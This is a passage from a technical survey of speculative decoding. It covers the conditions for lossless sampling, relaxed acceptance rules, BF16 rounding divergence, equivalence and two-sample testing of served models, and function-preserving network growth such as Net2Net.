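and the draft model does the same with qᵢ. This works like a race in which each token has a finishing time, and more probable tokens tend to finish sooner. The finishing times follow exponential distributions with rates pᵢ, so the chance that token i finishes first is exactly pᵢ.

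Suppose −ln(u) is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.2 for C. The target model's times are 1.2, 1 and 6, and the draft model's are 3, 0.6 and 4. Both models pick B, so the algorithm accepts it. If −ln(u) for B had been 0.5, the draft model would still have picked B, but the target model would have picked A, and the output would have been A. The draft model's probabilities don't affect the target model's choice in either case.

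| Verification rule | Proposals accepted in the example | Can a new draft model change the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | Yes |
| Exact match, separate random numbers | 31% | No |
| Exact match, shared random numbers | 69.4% | No |

The last two rows assume that the target model's random numbers for a given position are the same in every run. When the draft and target models share these numbers, acceptance is at least (1 − TV) / (1 + TV), which is 54% here, and for some pairs of distributions no method of this kind can do better. In tests on the Gemma models, agreement was often close to the standard rule's, and the target model's output was the same with either draft model as with none.

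*Speculative Decoding via Exponential Races* (Kobus and Gündüz, 2025) uses the same construction, extends it to trees of alternative proposals, and reports speeds similar to the standard method's. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) proves a conditional form of independence from the draft model when that model supplies several drafts at once.

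### Conditions that the proof requires

The theorem guarantees that the output follows whatever distribution the program uses as p, so p has to include every sampling setting. Temperature divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. Leviathan et al. and Chen et al. both apply these settings before comparing p with q. If a user restricts sampling to the two most likely tokens, the correct distribution in the example becomes (0.625, 0.375, 0). An algorithm that verifies against the original p would still output C 20% of the time.

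The draft model may use different settings from the target model, but q must be the distribution its proposals actually come from. Suppose the draft model always proposes its top token, B, while the algorithm still uses q = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The algorithm then accepts B 60% of the time and otherwise returns A, so C never appears. If the algorithm instead uses the true proposal distribution, q = (0, 1, 0), it accepts B 30% of the time and otherwise returns A or C in the ratio 5 to 2. The output then follows the target distribution, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

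The random number that decides acceptance must also be independent of the one that chose the proposal. If the program uses one number for both, it never accepts C, because it proposes C only when the number is at least 0.7 and accepts C only when the number is at most 0.667.

| Mistake | Correct output | Actual output | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing replacements from p | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.35, 0.39, 0.26) | 0.15 |
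| Leaving truncation out of p | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Using the wrong q for greedy proposals | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.3 |
| Using one random number twice | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.2 |

A program with any of these mistakes would still run and return plausible tokens, so reading a few outputs would probably not reveal the problem.

### Relaxed acceptance rules

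Some methods deliberately accept more proposals than the proof allows. At the extreme, accepting everything makes the output follow q, at a distance of 0.3 from p in the example. Yin and colleagues prove that there is a fixed exchange rate between speed and accuracy for a single token. If a rule accepts every proposal at least as often as the standard rule does, then with the best possible replacements

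chance of rejection + distance of the output from p = TV(p, q)

Lowering the rejection rate from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore moves the output at least 0.2 away from p. *Annealed Relaxation of Speculative Decoding for Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) also finds that no choice of replacements can fully correct the bias from a relaxed acceptance rule.

Leviathan and colleagues describe a relaxed rule called lenience, which multiplies q(x) by a factor ℓ below 1 before comparing it with p(x). A token can then become at most 1/ℓ times as likely as it should be, but it can become much less likely. With ℓ = 0.1, they estimated a speedup of 5 times on translation, compared with 2.5 times under the strict rule. They argue that some lenience may be reasonable because two models with the same design and training data would also differ slightly. Other methods verify against a mixture of p and q.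 *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the output distributions of several relaxed rules and places *DIVERSED* (2026) in the mixture group.

| Rule | Proposals accepted | Output | Distance from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 |
| Lenience, ℓ = 0.8 | 82.5% | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 0.125 |
| Equal mixture of p and q | 85% | (0.35, 0.4, 0.25) | 0.15 |
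| Lenience, ℓ = 0.5, or accepting everything | 100% | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.3 |

Small changes to each token's probability can compound over a text. If p and q did not change from one position to the next, a lenience of 0.8 would make a run of ten As about 6% (0.75¹⁰) as likely as under the target model.

Another group of rules accepts any proposal that survives truncation under the target model. If A and B survive, the correct truncated distribution is (0.625, 0.375, 0), but these rules sample from the truncated draft distribution, which is about (0.29, 0.71, 0). *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* argues that earlier evaluations hid this difference by comparing the rules with a target model that didn't use truncation. Truncation alone improves accuracy, which can offset the accuracy lost by sampling from the wrong distribution. Compared with a target model using the same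 truncation, one such rule scored 0.38 percentage points lower on grade-school mathematics and 6.67 points lower on the AIME mathematics contest. The AIME has few problems, so the size of the second gap is uncertain.

A relaxed rule can still preserve a benchmark score. In coding tests with a 72-billion-parameter model, versions of the rule that capped how far a token's probability could rise above the target model's solved about 75% of problems, similar to the strict rule. Versions without the cap solved between 50% and 66%. The capped versions still change the output distribution, so the result supports only a claim about coding accuracy.

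The speed gains can also be smaller than the number of tokens accepted per round suggests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested 360 combinations of five relaxed rules, six benchmarks and twelve pairs of models. At the most relaxed settings, the rules accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per round on average, but the completions were 1.54 times as long. In 114 combinations, the target model needed more passes than under the strict rule. Accuracy fell by at least two percentage points in 198 of the 300 combinations with graded answers. In one of the worst cases, the number of passes fell by more than half, but accuracy on a coding benchmark dropped from 58% to 2%.

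A few extreme cases raised the average length, but the median completion was only 1.08 times as long. One cautious rule, which can also reject tokens that the standard rule would accept, lost 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on average. Still, tokens accepted per round can't measure the benefit of a relaxed rule, because such a rule can change the length of completions. Under the strict rule, the distribution of lengths stays fixed, so accepting more tokens per round means fewer passes on average.

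### "Within hardware numerics"

The proof treats p as a fixed set of probabilities, but a real target model has to compute them. In speculative decoding, the model processes several tokens in one pass, while in ordinary decoding it processes one token at a time. The two kinds of pass may round differently, much like generating and reading in Qin and colleagues' tests of SGLang.

Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that the algorithm preserves the distribution "within hardware numerics". They didn't expect identical text even under greedy decoding, because a single different token can change everything after it. On ROUGE-2, which measures overlap with a reference summary, their greedy summaries scored 0.157 with ordinary decoding and 0.156 with speculative decoding. Identical summaries should get identical scores, so the two methods probably produced some different summaries.

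AWS's *Speculative Decoding (EAGLE3) in the vLLM Neuron Framework* makes the stronger claim that greedy outputs are "bit-exact". In exact arithmetic, the tokens would be identical to those from ordinary greedy decoding. On real hardware, they are identical only if the verification pass and the ordinary decoding pass pick the same top token at every position, including near-ties.

Chen and colleagues compared benchmark scores for random sampling. Ordinary decoding scored 0.112 on summaries and 45.1% on a coding test, while speculative decoding scored 0.114 and 47.0%. They regard these results as empirical confirmation that the draft model doesn't bias the output. The scores make a large error less likely but are weak evidence of equal distributions, since very different sets of answers can get the same score.

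The phrase "within hardware numerics" also sets no limit on the difference. If rounding changes p by at most δ in total variation distance at each position, the distributions over texts of n tokens can differ by up to nδ. For δ = 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, this bound is 0.1. The actual difference may be much smaller, and a later section describes measurements in BF16.

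## Testing the distribution guarantee in finite precision

Speculative decoding's checking pass can round differently from ordinary decoding because it processes more tokens at once. In ordinary decoding, each layer multiplies its weights by the values for a single token. To check four proposed tokens, the target model processes them together with the last accepted token, so each layer multiplies its weights by the values for five tokens. As with server batches of different sizes, the GPU library may use a kernel that adds the same products in a different order.

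Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured this in BF16 on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They ran the same text through the model in passes of different widths (the number of tokens processed together) and compared the logits at 2,459 positions. A single-token pass never gave exactly the same logits as a wider one. Widths 2 and 3 always agreed, as did widths 4, 5 and 6, but widths 2 and 5 agreed at only 76.5% of positions. An engine that checks a varying number of proposals can therefore round in several different ways within one text. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, found a similar effect on a laptop with a quantized model, which stores its weights in fewer bits. Reading the last tokens five at a time instead of one at a time shifted its logits by up to about 0.1.

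Such small shifts can change which token is chosen when the top logits are nearly tied. In one of Khan and Kumar R's examples, after the words "when the speed", ordinary decoding gave "is" a logit 0.125 higher than the runner-up's, a gap of one BF16 step for logits of that size. In the checking pass, the top two tokens were tied and the program chose "changes", so the two programs were continuing different texts from then on.

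### How often greedy text changes

In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) tested Orthrus, which its developers describe as strictly lossless. Orthrus adds to Qwen3-1.7B a component that proposes several tokens at once, which the original model then checks. The researchers generated up to 128 tokens for each of 1,190 prompts with greedy decoding and compared the outputs with those of Qwen3-1.7B alone. In BF16, 45% of the outputs matched exactly, compared with 87% in FP16 and 100% in FP32. A version of Orthrus that they trained themselves gave almost the same rates. For each version, only the number format changed between runs, so the differences almost certainly come from rounding rather than a mistake in the acceptance rule.

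The match rate in BF16 ranged from 88% for correcting English grammar to 11% for writing English poetry. The next word is usually obvious in a grammar correction, but a poem can continue in many ways. Outputs that diverged had an average perplexity of 1.28, compared with 1.11 for those that matched. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the text, and these values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 78% and 90%. Higher perplexity was still associated with divergence after the researchers accounted for the length and subject of each output.

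Khan and Kumar R found a similar rate with a simpler drafting method, which guesses that the text will continue as it did after an earlier occurrence of the same words. Checking four guesses per pass changed 90 of 150 outputs, or 60%, while repeating ordinary decoding changed none of 60. The share of changed outputs rose with length, from 32% by the 64th token to 60% by the 128th. Other routine changes had similar effects. Padding the prompts changed 68% of outputs, and running four prompts together changed 69%. In all three tests, outputs first differed only where the top two logits in ordinary decoding were at most 0.375 apart, which was true of 10.9% of positions.

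The percentage of matching tokens also depends on which text each program reads. In a same-prefix comparison, both programs read the same preceding text at every position, so an early mismatch can't affect later ones. In a free-running comparison, each program continues its own text. *FACT* (Fares, Hajj Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports both comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in BF16. Same-prefix agreement was 99.0% (12,672 of 12,800 positions), but free-running agreement was 79.9%. In FP32, speculative and ordinary decoding agreed at all 52,224 positions tested.

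A mismatch rate of 1% per token is enough to change most long texts. If mismatches were independent, about 72% of 128-token outputs would contain at least one. Free-running agreement is closer to what a user would notice, but same-prefix agreement is more useful for finding bugs, because rounding can't easily explain a mismatch where one token's logit is far above the others. Fares and colleagues found no such case. At all 128 mismatches, the top two logits were at most two BF16 steps apart, and in about 92% they were exactly tied.

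### The cost of removing the differences

Khan and Kumar R tried to repair speculative decoding by using a single-token pass to recompute each near-tie, which they defined as a gap of at most 0.375 between the top two logits. They had set this threshold using separate prompts. The repair barely helped, as 58 of 100 outputs still differed from ordinary decoding, compared with 61 for unrepaired speculative decoding on the same prompts.

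The repair failed because of the KV cache. When the target model accepts a token, the engine keeps the values that the multi-token pass computed for it, and every later pass reads them. The researchers measured the errors from the pass and from the cache separately at 5,253 positions. A multi-token pass changed the top token 40 times when it read a cache from ordinary decoding, and a single-token pass changed it 42 times when it read a cache from multi-token passes. Recomputing a close decision from a multi-token cache is therefore about as unreliable as the original check. Even a hypothetical repair with perfect detection of wrong tokens left 49 of 100 outputs different when it used this cache.

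| Method | Outputs that differ from ordinary decoding | Target-model passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, repeated | 0 of 60 | 1 |
| Speculative decoding, four guesses | 90 of 150 | 0.75 |
| Recompute near-ties | 58 of 100 | 0.86 |
| Rebuild the last 16 cache entries first | 19 of 60 | 2.37 |
| Rebuild the cache for all generated tokens first | 0 of 100 | 7.24 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.125 | 0 of 100 | 3.55 |
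| Process five tokens in every pass | 66 of 100 | 0.75 |

Rebuilding the cache with single-token passes removes every difference, but it takes more passes than ordinary decoding, and the purpose of drafting is to take fewer. A more careful implementation would need fewer passes than this program, which rebuilt the whole generated part of the cache at every near-tie. But if exact agreement requires a single-token pass for every cached token, no implementation can take fewer passes than ordinary decoding.

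The test in the last row changes the reference so that every pass processes five tokens, with filler tokens in any unused places, whether or not there are guesses to check. Decoding with and without guesses then gave identical text on all 100 prompts without requiring extra passes, although a five-token pass does more arithmetic than a single-token one. Batch-invariant kernels rely on the same principle.

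This text still differs from the text that single-token decoding produces, but it is not necessarily less accurate. Across 5,380 positions, the top token in BF16 differed from that of an FP32 copy of the model 34 times with single-token decoding and 24 times with the multi-token pass. A team that can choose its reference can therefore use speculative decoding and still get reproducible text. These results come from one GPU and mostly from one small model, although a model almost three times as large had a similar rate of changed outputs.

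### Should a test require the same tokens?

Koziev and colleagues want evaluations of "lossless" methods to compare exact token sequences as well as task scores, and to state the number format. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, calls token identity "a poor standard" for deciding whether a model's output is unchanged. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model with greedy decoding on two machines, the texts diverged after a few hundred tokens, so the model would fail a test of token identity against itself.

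This objection is weaker when both programs run on the same machine. In Khan and Kumar R's test, ordinary decoding always reproduced its own text, so it was meaningful to claim that speculative decoding gives identical greedy output, but the claim proved false. Exact comparison in FP32 is also a good way to find bugs, because FP32 removes most rounding differences, while an error in caching or token position would probably remain.

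However, a greedy test can't check the rule for random sampling. Programs with any of the four sampling mistakes in the previous section's table would pass it, because when one token has all the probability, they still replace a wrong proposal with that token. Under random sampling, even two correct programs usually produce different text.

The researchers also disagree about how much a changed token matters. The evidence so far suggests that most changes are harmless, though it covers few tasks. In one of Koziev and colleagues' examples, ordinary decoding produced the statement that fluoride "may create damage", and Orthrus produced "may cause damage". Orthrus scored 42.4% on school mathematics in BF16, compared with 40.0% for the original model, and 36.6% on a coding test, compared with 40.2%. Both differences are too uncertain to count as real changes. Khan and Kumar R looked at 52 multiple-choice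 answers where speculative decoding had changed the text and both versions named an option. The option was the same every time. They couldn't make the same check for mathematics because most of those outputs stopped at the 128-token limit before reaching an answer.

### Kaplan's two null conditions

Kaplan compares the quality of outputs instead of their tokens. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rates each response from 1 to 7 without being told which system wrote it. For each of 220 prompts, Kaplan samples the unmodified model twice and each modified version once. A modified version's score on a prompt is its rating minus the average of the unmodified model's two ratings.

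The design includes two comparisons in which the true difference is known to be zero. The first compares the two samples from the unmodified model. Because they come from the same distribution, the expected difference is zero however biased the judge is, so any consistent difference points to a fault in the judging or analysis. The second compares the unmodified model with strict speculative decoding, which preserves the distribution by theorem. If the first comparison gives zero and the second doesn't, the fault is probably in the program. This check exposed two defects while Kaplan was developing the code.

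Kaplan decided before the main run that a difference of less than 0.3 points would be too small to matter. A version counts as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for its average score lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. The table gives the wider 95% intervals.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample from the unmodified model | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.08) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
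| Strict speculative decoding | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) |
| Speculative decoding with a lenience of 0.2 | −0.02 (−0.14 to 0.10) | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.03) |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) | −0.10 (−0.24 to 0.04) |
| Weights stored in 3 bits | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | −1.84 (−2.08 to −1.60) |

The first four versions are equivalent to the original by this standard. The 3-bit versions are clearly worse, which shows that the judge can detect a real loss. The lenient rule shows that judged equivalence is a weaker standard than having the same output distribution. This rule accepts almost every proposal from a 4-bit draft model, so its output distribution differs from the target model's, yet the judge found no loss of quality.

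The result for strict speculative decoding on Llama is harder to interpret. It is within the 0.3-point bound but significantly below zero, the value implied by the theorem. The loss was concentrated in hard mathematics and programming problems, where responses averaged 1,185 tokens instead of 874. To test whether rounding was responsible, Kaplan had the unmodified model draft for itself, but the result, −0.16 with an interval from −0.56 to 0.24, was too imprecise to tell. The loss could also be due to chance. If the four null results in the table were independent, there would be a 19% probability that at least one 95% interval would exclude zero.

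Most of the noise comes from the models rather than the judge. When the judge rated the same Qwen response twice, the ratings typically varied by about 0.26 points, while the difference between the ratings of two fresh responses had a standard deviation of 0.94. Narrowing an interval therefore takes more prompts, and halving its width takes four times as many. The judge also can't detect improvements or small losses on easy tasks. It gave every ordinary Qwen response to the arithmetic problems a 7, so Kaplan had to compare the answers directly.

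### Why "no significant difference" isn't equivalence

A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two systems are the same, and data from a small test rarely do. Fares and colleagues gave 60 school mathematics problems to a model with and without speculative decoding, and the two versions had the same score. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −6.7 to 6.7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both no change and a loss of more than six points. The researchers say that it doesn't establish equivalence.

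An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the systems differ by at least some margin m. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of m or more and the other to rule out a gain of m or more. Passing both at the 5% level is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval for the difference lying between −m and m. With too little data, the interval is too wide to fit and the system fails, so a lack of data alone can't lead to a claim of equivalence.

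A difference test can also detect a difference in a result that passes an equivalence test. Kaplan's Llama result was significantly different from zero but equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.3 points. Testers have to choose the margin before seeing the data, because almost any result would pass with a margin chosen afterwards.

### Comparing samples of text

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops one that, like TAO, checks whether a company is serving the open model that a customer pays for. The customer needs only samples from the service and from a trusted copy of the model.

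The test relies on a measure of similarity between two outputs. If P and Q are the two distributions, it estimates

average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

This quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when P and Q are equal. In the three-token example from the previous section, the correct distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a program that draws replacements from p produces (0.35, 0.39, 0.26). Let the similarity be 1 if two tokens match and 0 otherwise. Two tokens from the correct program match with probability 0.38, two from the faulty program with probability 0.3422, and one from each with probability 0.344. The discrepancy is 0.38 + 0.3422 − 0.688 = 0.0342, which is also the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. To check whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce, the tester can pool the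 two sets of samples, split the pool at random many times and recalculate the discrepancy for each split.

Long texts almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two completions have the same token. This works with few samples but can miss differences between distributions. Suppose one program outputs "AA" or "BB" with equal probability and another outputs "AB" or "BA" with equal probability. In both programs, A and B are equally likely at each position, so the discrepancy is zero even though the programs never output the same text.

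The researchers tested the method on 50-token continuations of 25 prompts. With ten samples per prompt, its median power was 77.4%, so it detected a typical quantized or watermarked model about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling FP16 from FP32, a difference similar to those caused by speculative decoding. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, we would expect one or two alarms if every service had run its model faithfully.

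The number of samples needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks. Suppose a test looks only at how often one token appears, has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and should detect a real difference 80% of the time. If the token's true probabilities under the two programs are a and b, the test needs about

7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

samples from each program.

| Token's probability in the two programs | Samples needed from each |
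|---|---|
| 50% and 35% | about 170 |
| 50% and 49% | about 39,000 |
| 50% and 49.9% | about 3.9 million |

Detecting a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) derives the same square law for a service that diverts a share ε of its requests to another model. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² when the two models' responses are difficult to tell apart, but only in proportion to 1/ε when some responses clearly identify the other model. If a service sends 1% of requests to a model that always gives an answer the advertised model never gives, about 300 requests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing that answer.

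Chordiya tested speculative decoding directly, using a two-sample test to compare token frequencies in about 9,200 tokens of speculative output and as many tokens of ordinary output from the same 100 prompts. The p-value was 0.976, which is no evidence of a difference. Chordiya notes that this only limits how large a difference could be. The limit is looser than 9,200 independent samples would give, because tokens in the same text depend on one another. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* counts separate requests instead of tokens for this reason. Pooled frequencies also ignore context, so two programs could produce the same tokens equally often but in different places.

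Another of Chordiya's tests checked the acceptance rule by itself, which took less compute because it didn't involve running a language model. It made 50,000 draws for each of four pairs of made-up distributions over 30 tokens and compared the results with the known correct probabilities. All four agreed within sampling error. With that many draws, the test would easily detect a mistake that moves 15% of the probability, such as drawing replacements from p in the three-token example.

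Later tests of commercial services address other weaknesses. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares the responses to each prompt separately and then combines the p-values, because a dishonest service might recognize some test prompts and use the right model only for those. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses. There are few possible choices, so with enough samples its test can detect any difference in how often each is made.

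Two honest services that run the same weights with different kernels don't have exactly equal distributions, so a large enough test of exact equality will flag one of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead tests whether a service differs more than legitimate ones do. It first adjusts for small overall shifts, then counts unusually unlikely responses and compares the count with those from a pool of acceptable configurations. On 26 honest services, it raised no more false alarms than its target allowed, and it needed a few hundred requests to detect a service that substituted another model 10% of the time. A large-sample test of speculative decoding needs a similar allowance for rounding.

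### Comparing probabilities directly

A tester who can read both models' probabilities needs only one pass through each to see that a token has a probability of 50% in one and 49% in the other. A test based on samples would need about 39,000 draws from each model to detect this difference. The tester still needs many different texts, since the difference varies from one position to the next. Some tests use probabilities from only one of the models. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that takes a single response from a service and checks how its tokens rank among the probabilities of a trusted local model.

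Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) measure closeness with the expected acceptance rate in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*. They sum min(p(x), q(x)) over the most likely tokens at each position, then average over positions. The result is essentially 1 minus the total variation distance, or equivalently the acceptance rate of strict speculative decoding.

Kaplan's experiment with a model drafting for itself gives a rough measurement of this kind for BF16. The algorithm should have accepted every proposal but rejected 0.7%, which suggests that single-token and multi-token passes differ by about 0.007 in total variation distance at an average position. The worst-case bound from the previous section adds these distances up over the text. It reaches 1, the largest possible distance, after about 143 tokens, so it guarantees nothing for longer texts. The actual distance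 between the distributions of whole texts could be much smaller.

Comparing probabilities tests the numbers that go into the sampling rule but not the rule itself, so it would miss all four mistakes in the previous section's table unless someone compares the final output distribution. The comparison also treats every token as equally important. The 3-bit version of Qwen had an acceptance rate of 0.84 on English prose and 0.95 on arithmetic, but its quality fell most on hard mathematics and programming problems, where its acceptance rate was higher than on prose. In an earlier experiment by Kaplan, replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, while replacing a punctuation mark changed it 3.3% of the time.

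### Equal scores with different answers

Benchmark scores are the most common evidence that an optimization is harmless, but they can hide many changed answers. If the new version misses ten questions that the old one got right and correctly answers ten that the old one missed, the score stays the same. These changes between right and wrong are called answer flips.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) counted the answers that flipped between right and wrong in 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The median change in score was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of answers that flipped was 12%. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, yet some answers had flipped in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

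Flip counts also need a baseline, because a model that samples at random can produce different outcomes on the same problem. On Kaplan's 40 hard problems, two runs of the unmodified Qwen model had different outcomes on 9. A modified version with 9 flips would therefore differ from the original no more than the original's two runs differed from each other. The scoring program can affect results even more than the model does. In one of Singh's tests, changing how the program extracted answers raised a mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6% from identical output.

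Helcig and colleagues define two kinds of "statistically lossless" quantization. A compressed model is *task-lossless* if its benchmark accuracy stays within the variation that random sampling causes in the original. It is *distribution-lossless* if its expected acceptance rate is at least 0.99. Their method met the first standard with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, but needed 5 to 6 bits for the second. A model can therefore keep its benchmark accuracy even when its output distribution has noticeably changed. Even the second standard isn't strict distributional equality, because it allows an average distance of 0.01 at each token, slightly more than the rounding difference in Kaplan's experiment.

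Flips also determine how many questions an equivalence test needs. If d is the share of questions that flip and m is the margin, Singh's formula for an 80% chance of passing when the true scores are equal is

n ≈ 6.18 × d / m²

Singh used 1,000 school mathematics questions to compare two ways of storing a model's weights in 4 bits. The average scores differed by 0.58 points, while 17.66% of answers flipped. Showing that the scores are equivalent within 2 points would take 6.18 × 0.1766 / 0.02², or about 2,730 questions, and a margin of 1 point would take four times as many. The test needs even more questions if the true scores differ slightly.

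Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance, and none came with question-by-question answers for the tasks in the claim, so readers couldn't count the flips themselves.

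## Networks that are equal only at initialization

Engineers who enlarge a trained network usually choose the new weights so that the larger network at first computes the same function as the small one. This lets it start from what the small network has learned. Its behavior has to change eventually, because the goal is a better model, whereas an engineer who replaces a kernel or speeds up decoding wants the model to keep behaving as before.

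*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) proposed starting a larger network with the same function as a smaller trained one, for image classifiers that could take a month to train, and gave three reasons. The larger network is as accurate as the small one from the start, so it needs no training to recover lost accuracy. Any later improvement is an improvement on the small network. It is also safe to train all the weights at once. New parts with random outputs can cause harmful gradients in the old parts, so some earlier methods froze the old weights.

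### Copying units and dividing their weights

To widen a layer, Net2Net copies some of its units (hidden values) together with their incoming weights, so each copy computes the same value as the original. If a unit now appears c times, Net2Net divides the outgoing weights of each by c, so together they contribute as much as the single unit did.

In the two-input network from the first section, the outputs were y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2 and y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2. Copying h₂ into a new unit h₃ gives

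y₁ = 2h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 0.5h₃ + 2 and y₂ = −h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + 2.

For the input (1, 0), the hidden values are now (0, 2, 2), and the output is still (0, −2). The two networks are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their outputs differ. With three copies, a weight of 1 becomes 1/3, which BF16 stores as about 0.33398, so the three weights add up to about 1.002.

Net2Net deepens a network by inserting a layer whose weight matrix is the identity. If the activation function is relu, which replaces negative values with zero, the values entering the new layer are already zero or positive and pass through unchanged. This doesn't work with a sigmoid, which would change them. If the network uses batch normalization, which rescales each unit by its average and spread, Net2Net measures these statistics on training data and sets the new layer's scale and offset to undo the rescaling.

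Chen and colleagues tested Net2Net widening on ImageNet, a standard image collection, starting from a trained network with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers. The widened network reached roughly its final accuracy after 3 million training steps. A network of the same size that started from random weights reached the same accuracy but needed about 2 million more steps.

### Adding parts that start at zero

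Another approach leaves the old units unchanged and adds new parts whose output is zero. Gesmundo and Maile use it for their six transformer expansions.

One of these enlarges the MLP, a small two-layer network inside each transformer layer. For an input X, the MLP computes

MLP(X) = relu(XW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The expansion adds columns M to W₁, entries m to b₁ and rows of zeros to W₂. The values in M and m can be anything. Because relu acts on each number separately, the hidden values are now the old ones followed by the new ones:

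[relu(XW₁ + b₁), relu(XM + m)]

Multiplying by the enlarged W₂ gives relu(XW₁ + b₁)W₂ + relu(XM + m) · 0. The second term is zero, so the result is unchanged.

Another expansion lengthens the vector that each layer passes to the next, from h numbers to ĥ, by appending zeros. This affects RMSNorm, a normalization step that divides each number by the vector's root mean square and multiplies it by a learned scale g:

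xⱼ · gⱼ / √((1/h) Σ xᵢ²)

The extra zeros don't change the sum of squares, but the mean square is that sum divided by ĥ instead of h. Padding a vector from 2 numbers to 8, for example, halves its root mean square and so doubles the normalized values. The expansion compensates by multiplying g by √(h/ĥ), which is ½ in this case.

The rest of the proof follows the vector through the network:

1. The vector that enters the first layer is the old one followed by zeros.
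2. If the vector entering a layer has this form, the rescaled normalization returns the old normalized vector followed by zeros.
3. In the matrices that read this vector, the new rows multiply only zeros, so attention and the MLP compute the same internal values as before.
4. In the matrices that write the results, the new columns are zero, so the layer adds nothing in the new positions. The vector that leaves the layer again has the old values followed by zeros.

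The final output matrix also multiplies the new positions by zero, so the model's output doesn't change. The paper's formula leaves out the small constant ε that real implementations usually add under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. With ε included, the proof works only if the expansion also multiplies ε by h/ĥ.

Adding zero causes no rounding, so new layers that initially add zero to their input can preserve a network's outputs very precisely. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, enlarged a language model from 12 layers and 253 million parameters to 48 layers and 857 million. Each new block B turns its input x into x + α · B(x), where the gate α starts at zero. On a batch of held-out text, the largest difference between the original and enlarged models' logits was 0.00.

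### Growth methods that change the function

Other methods that aim to preserve the function do so only in some architectures. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five earlier methods for growing transformers, none of which preserved the function in every case.

A common cause is layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a layer's values are (1, 2, 6), with a mean of 3. Appending copies of the second and first values gives (1, 2, 6, 2, 1), with a mean of 2.4 and a smaller standard deviation. The first value now normalizes to −0.75 instead of −0.93, and dividing the outgoing weights can't correct this. Copying preserves the mean and standard deviation for all inputs only if every unit gets the same number of copies. Net2Net can therefore grow such a layer from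 384 units to 768, but not from 512 to 768. Appending zeros also changes the mean. RMSNorm avoids this problem because it doesn't subtract the mean.

Adding depth causes different failures. Many methods stack or insert copies of trained layers, which process the data a second time and change the output. One method sets the normalization weights in each new layer to zero. In GPT-style models, which normalize before attention and the MLP, the new layer then returns its input unchanged. BERT-style models normalize after adding the attention and MLP outputs to the input, so zero weights make the new layer return only zeros.

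Yao and colleagues solve both problems with masks. At first, a mask of zero hides the new units and leaves them out of the mean and standard deviation. For a new layer, the network computes

c · Layer(x) + (1 − c) · x

where c is the mask. It starts at 0, so the network skips the layer, and rises to 1 during training. The new weights can start at any values because the mask hides them. In the main experiments, the masks took 5,000 steps to rise. In a smaller test, 500 steps worked as well.

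### The same output with different gradients

A small example shows what these methods don't preserve. Let a network compute y = v · relu(w · x), with x = w = v = 1. The target is 0, the loss is y²/2 and the learning rate is 0.1. The output is 1, and the gradients are

∂L/∂v = y · relu(w · x) = 1 and ∂L/∂w = y · v · x = 1.

One step lowers both weights to 0.9, and the output becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

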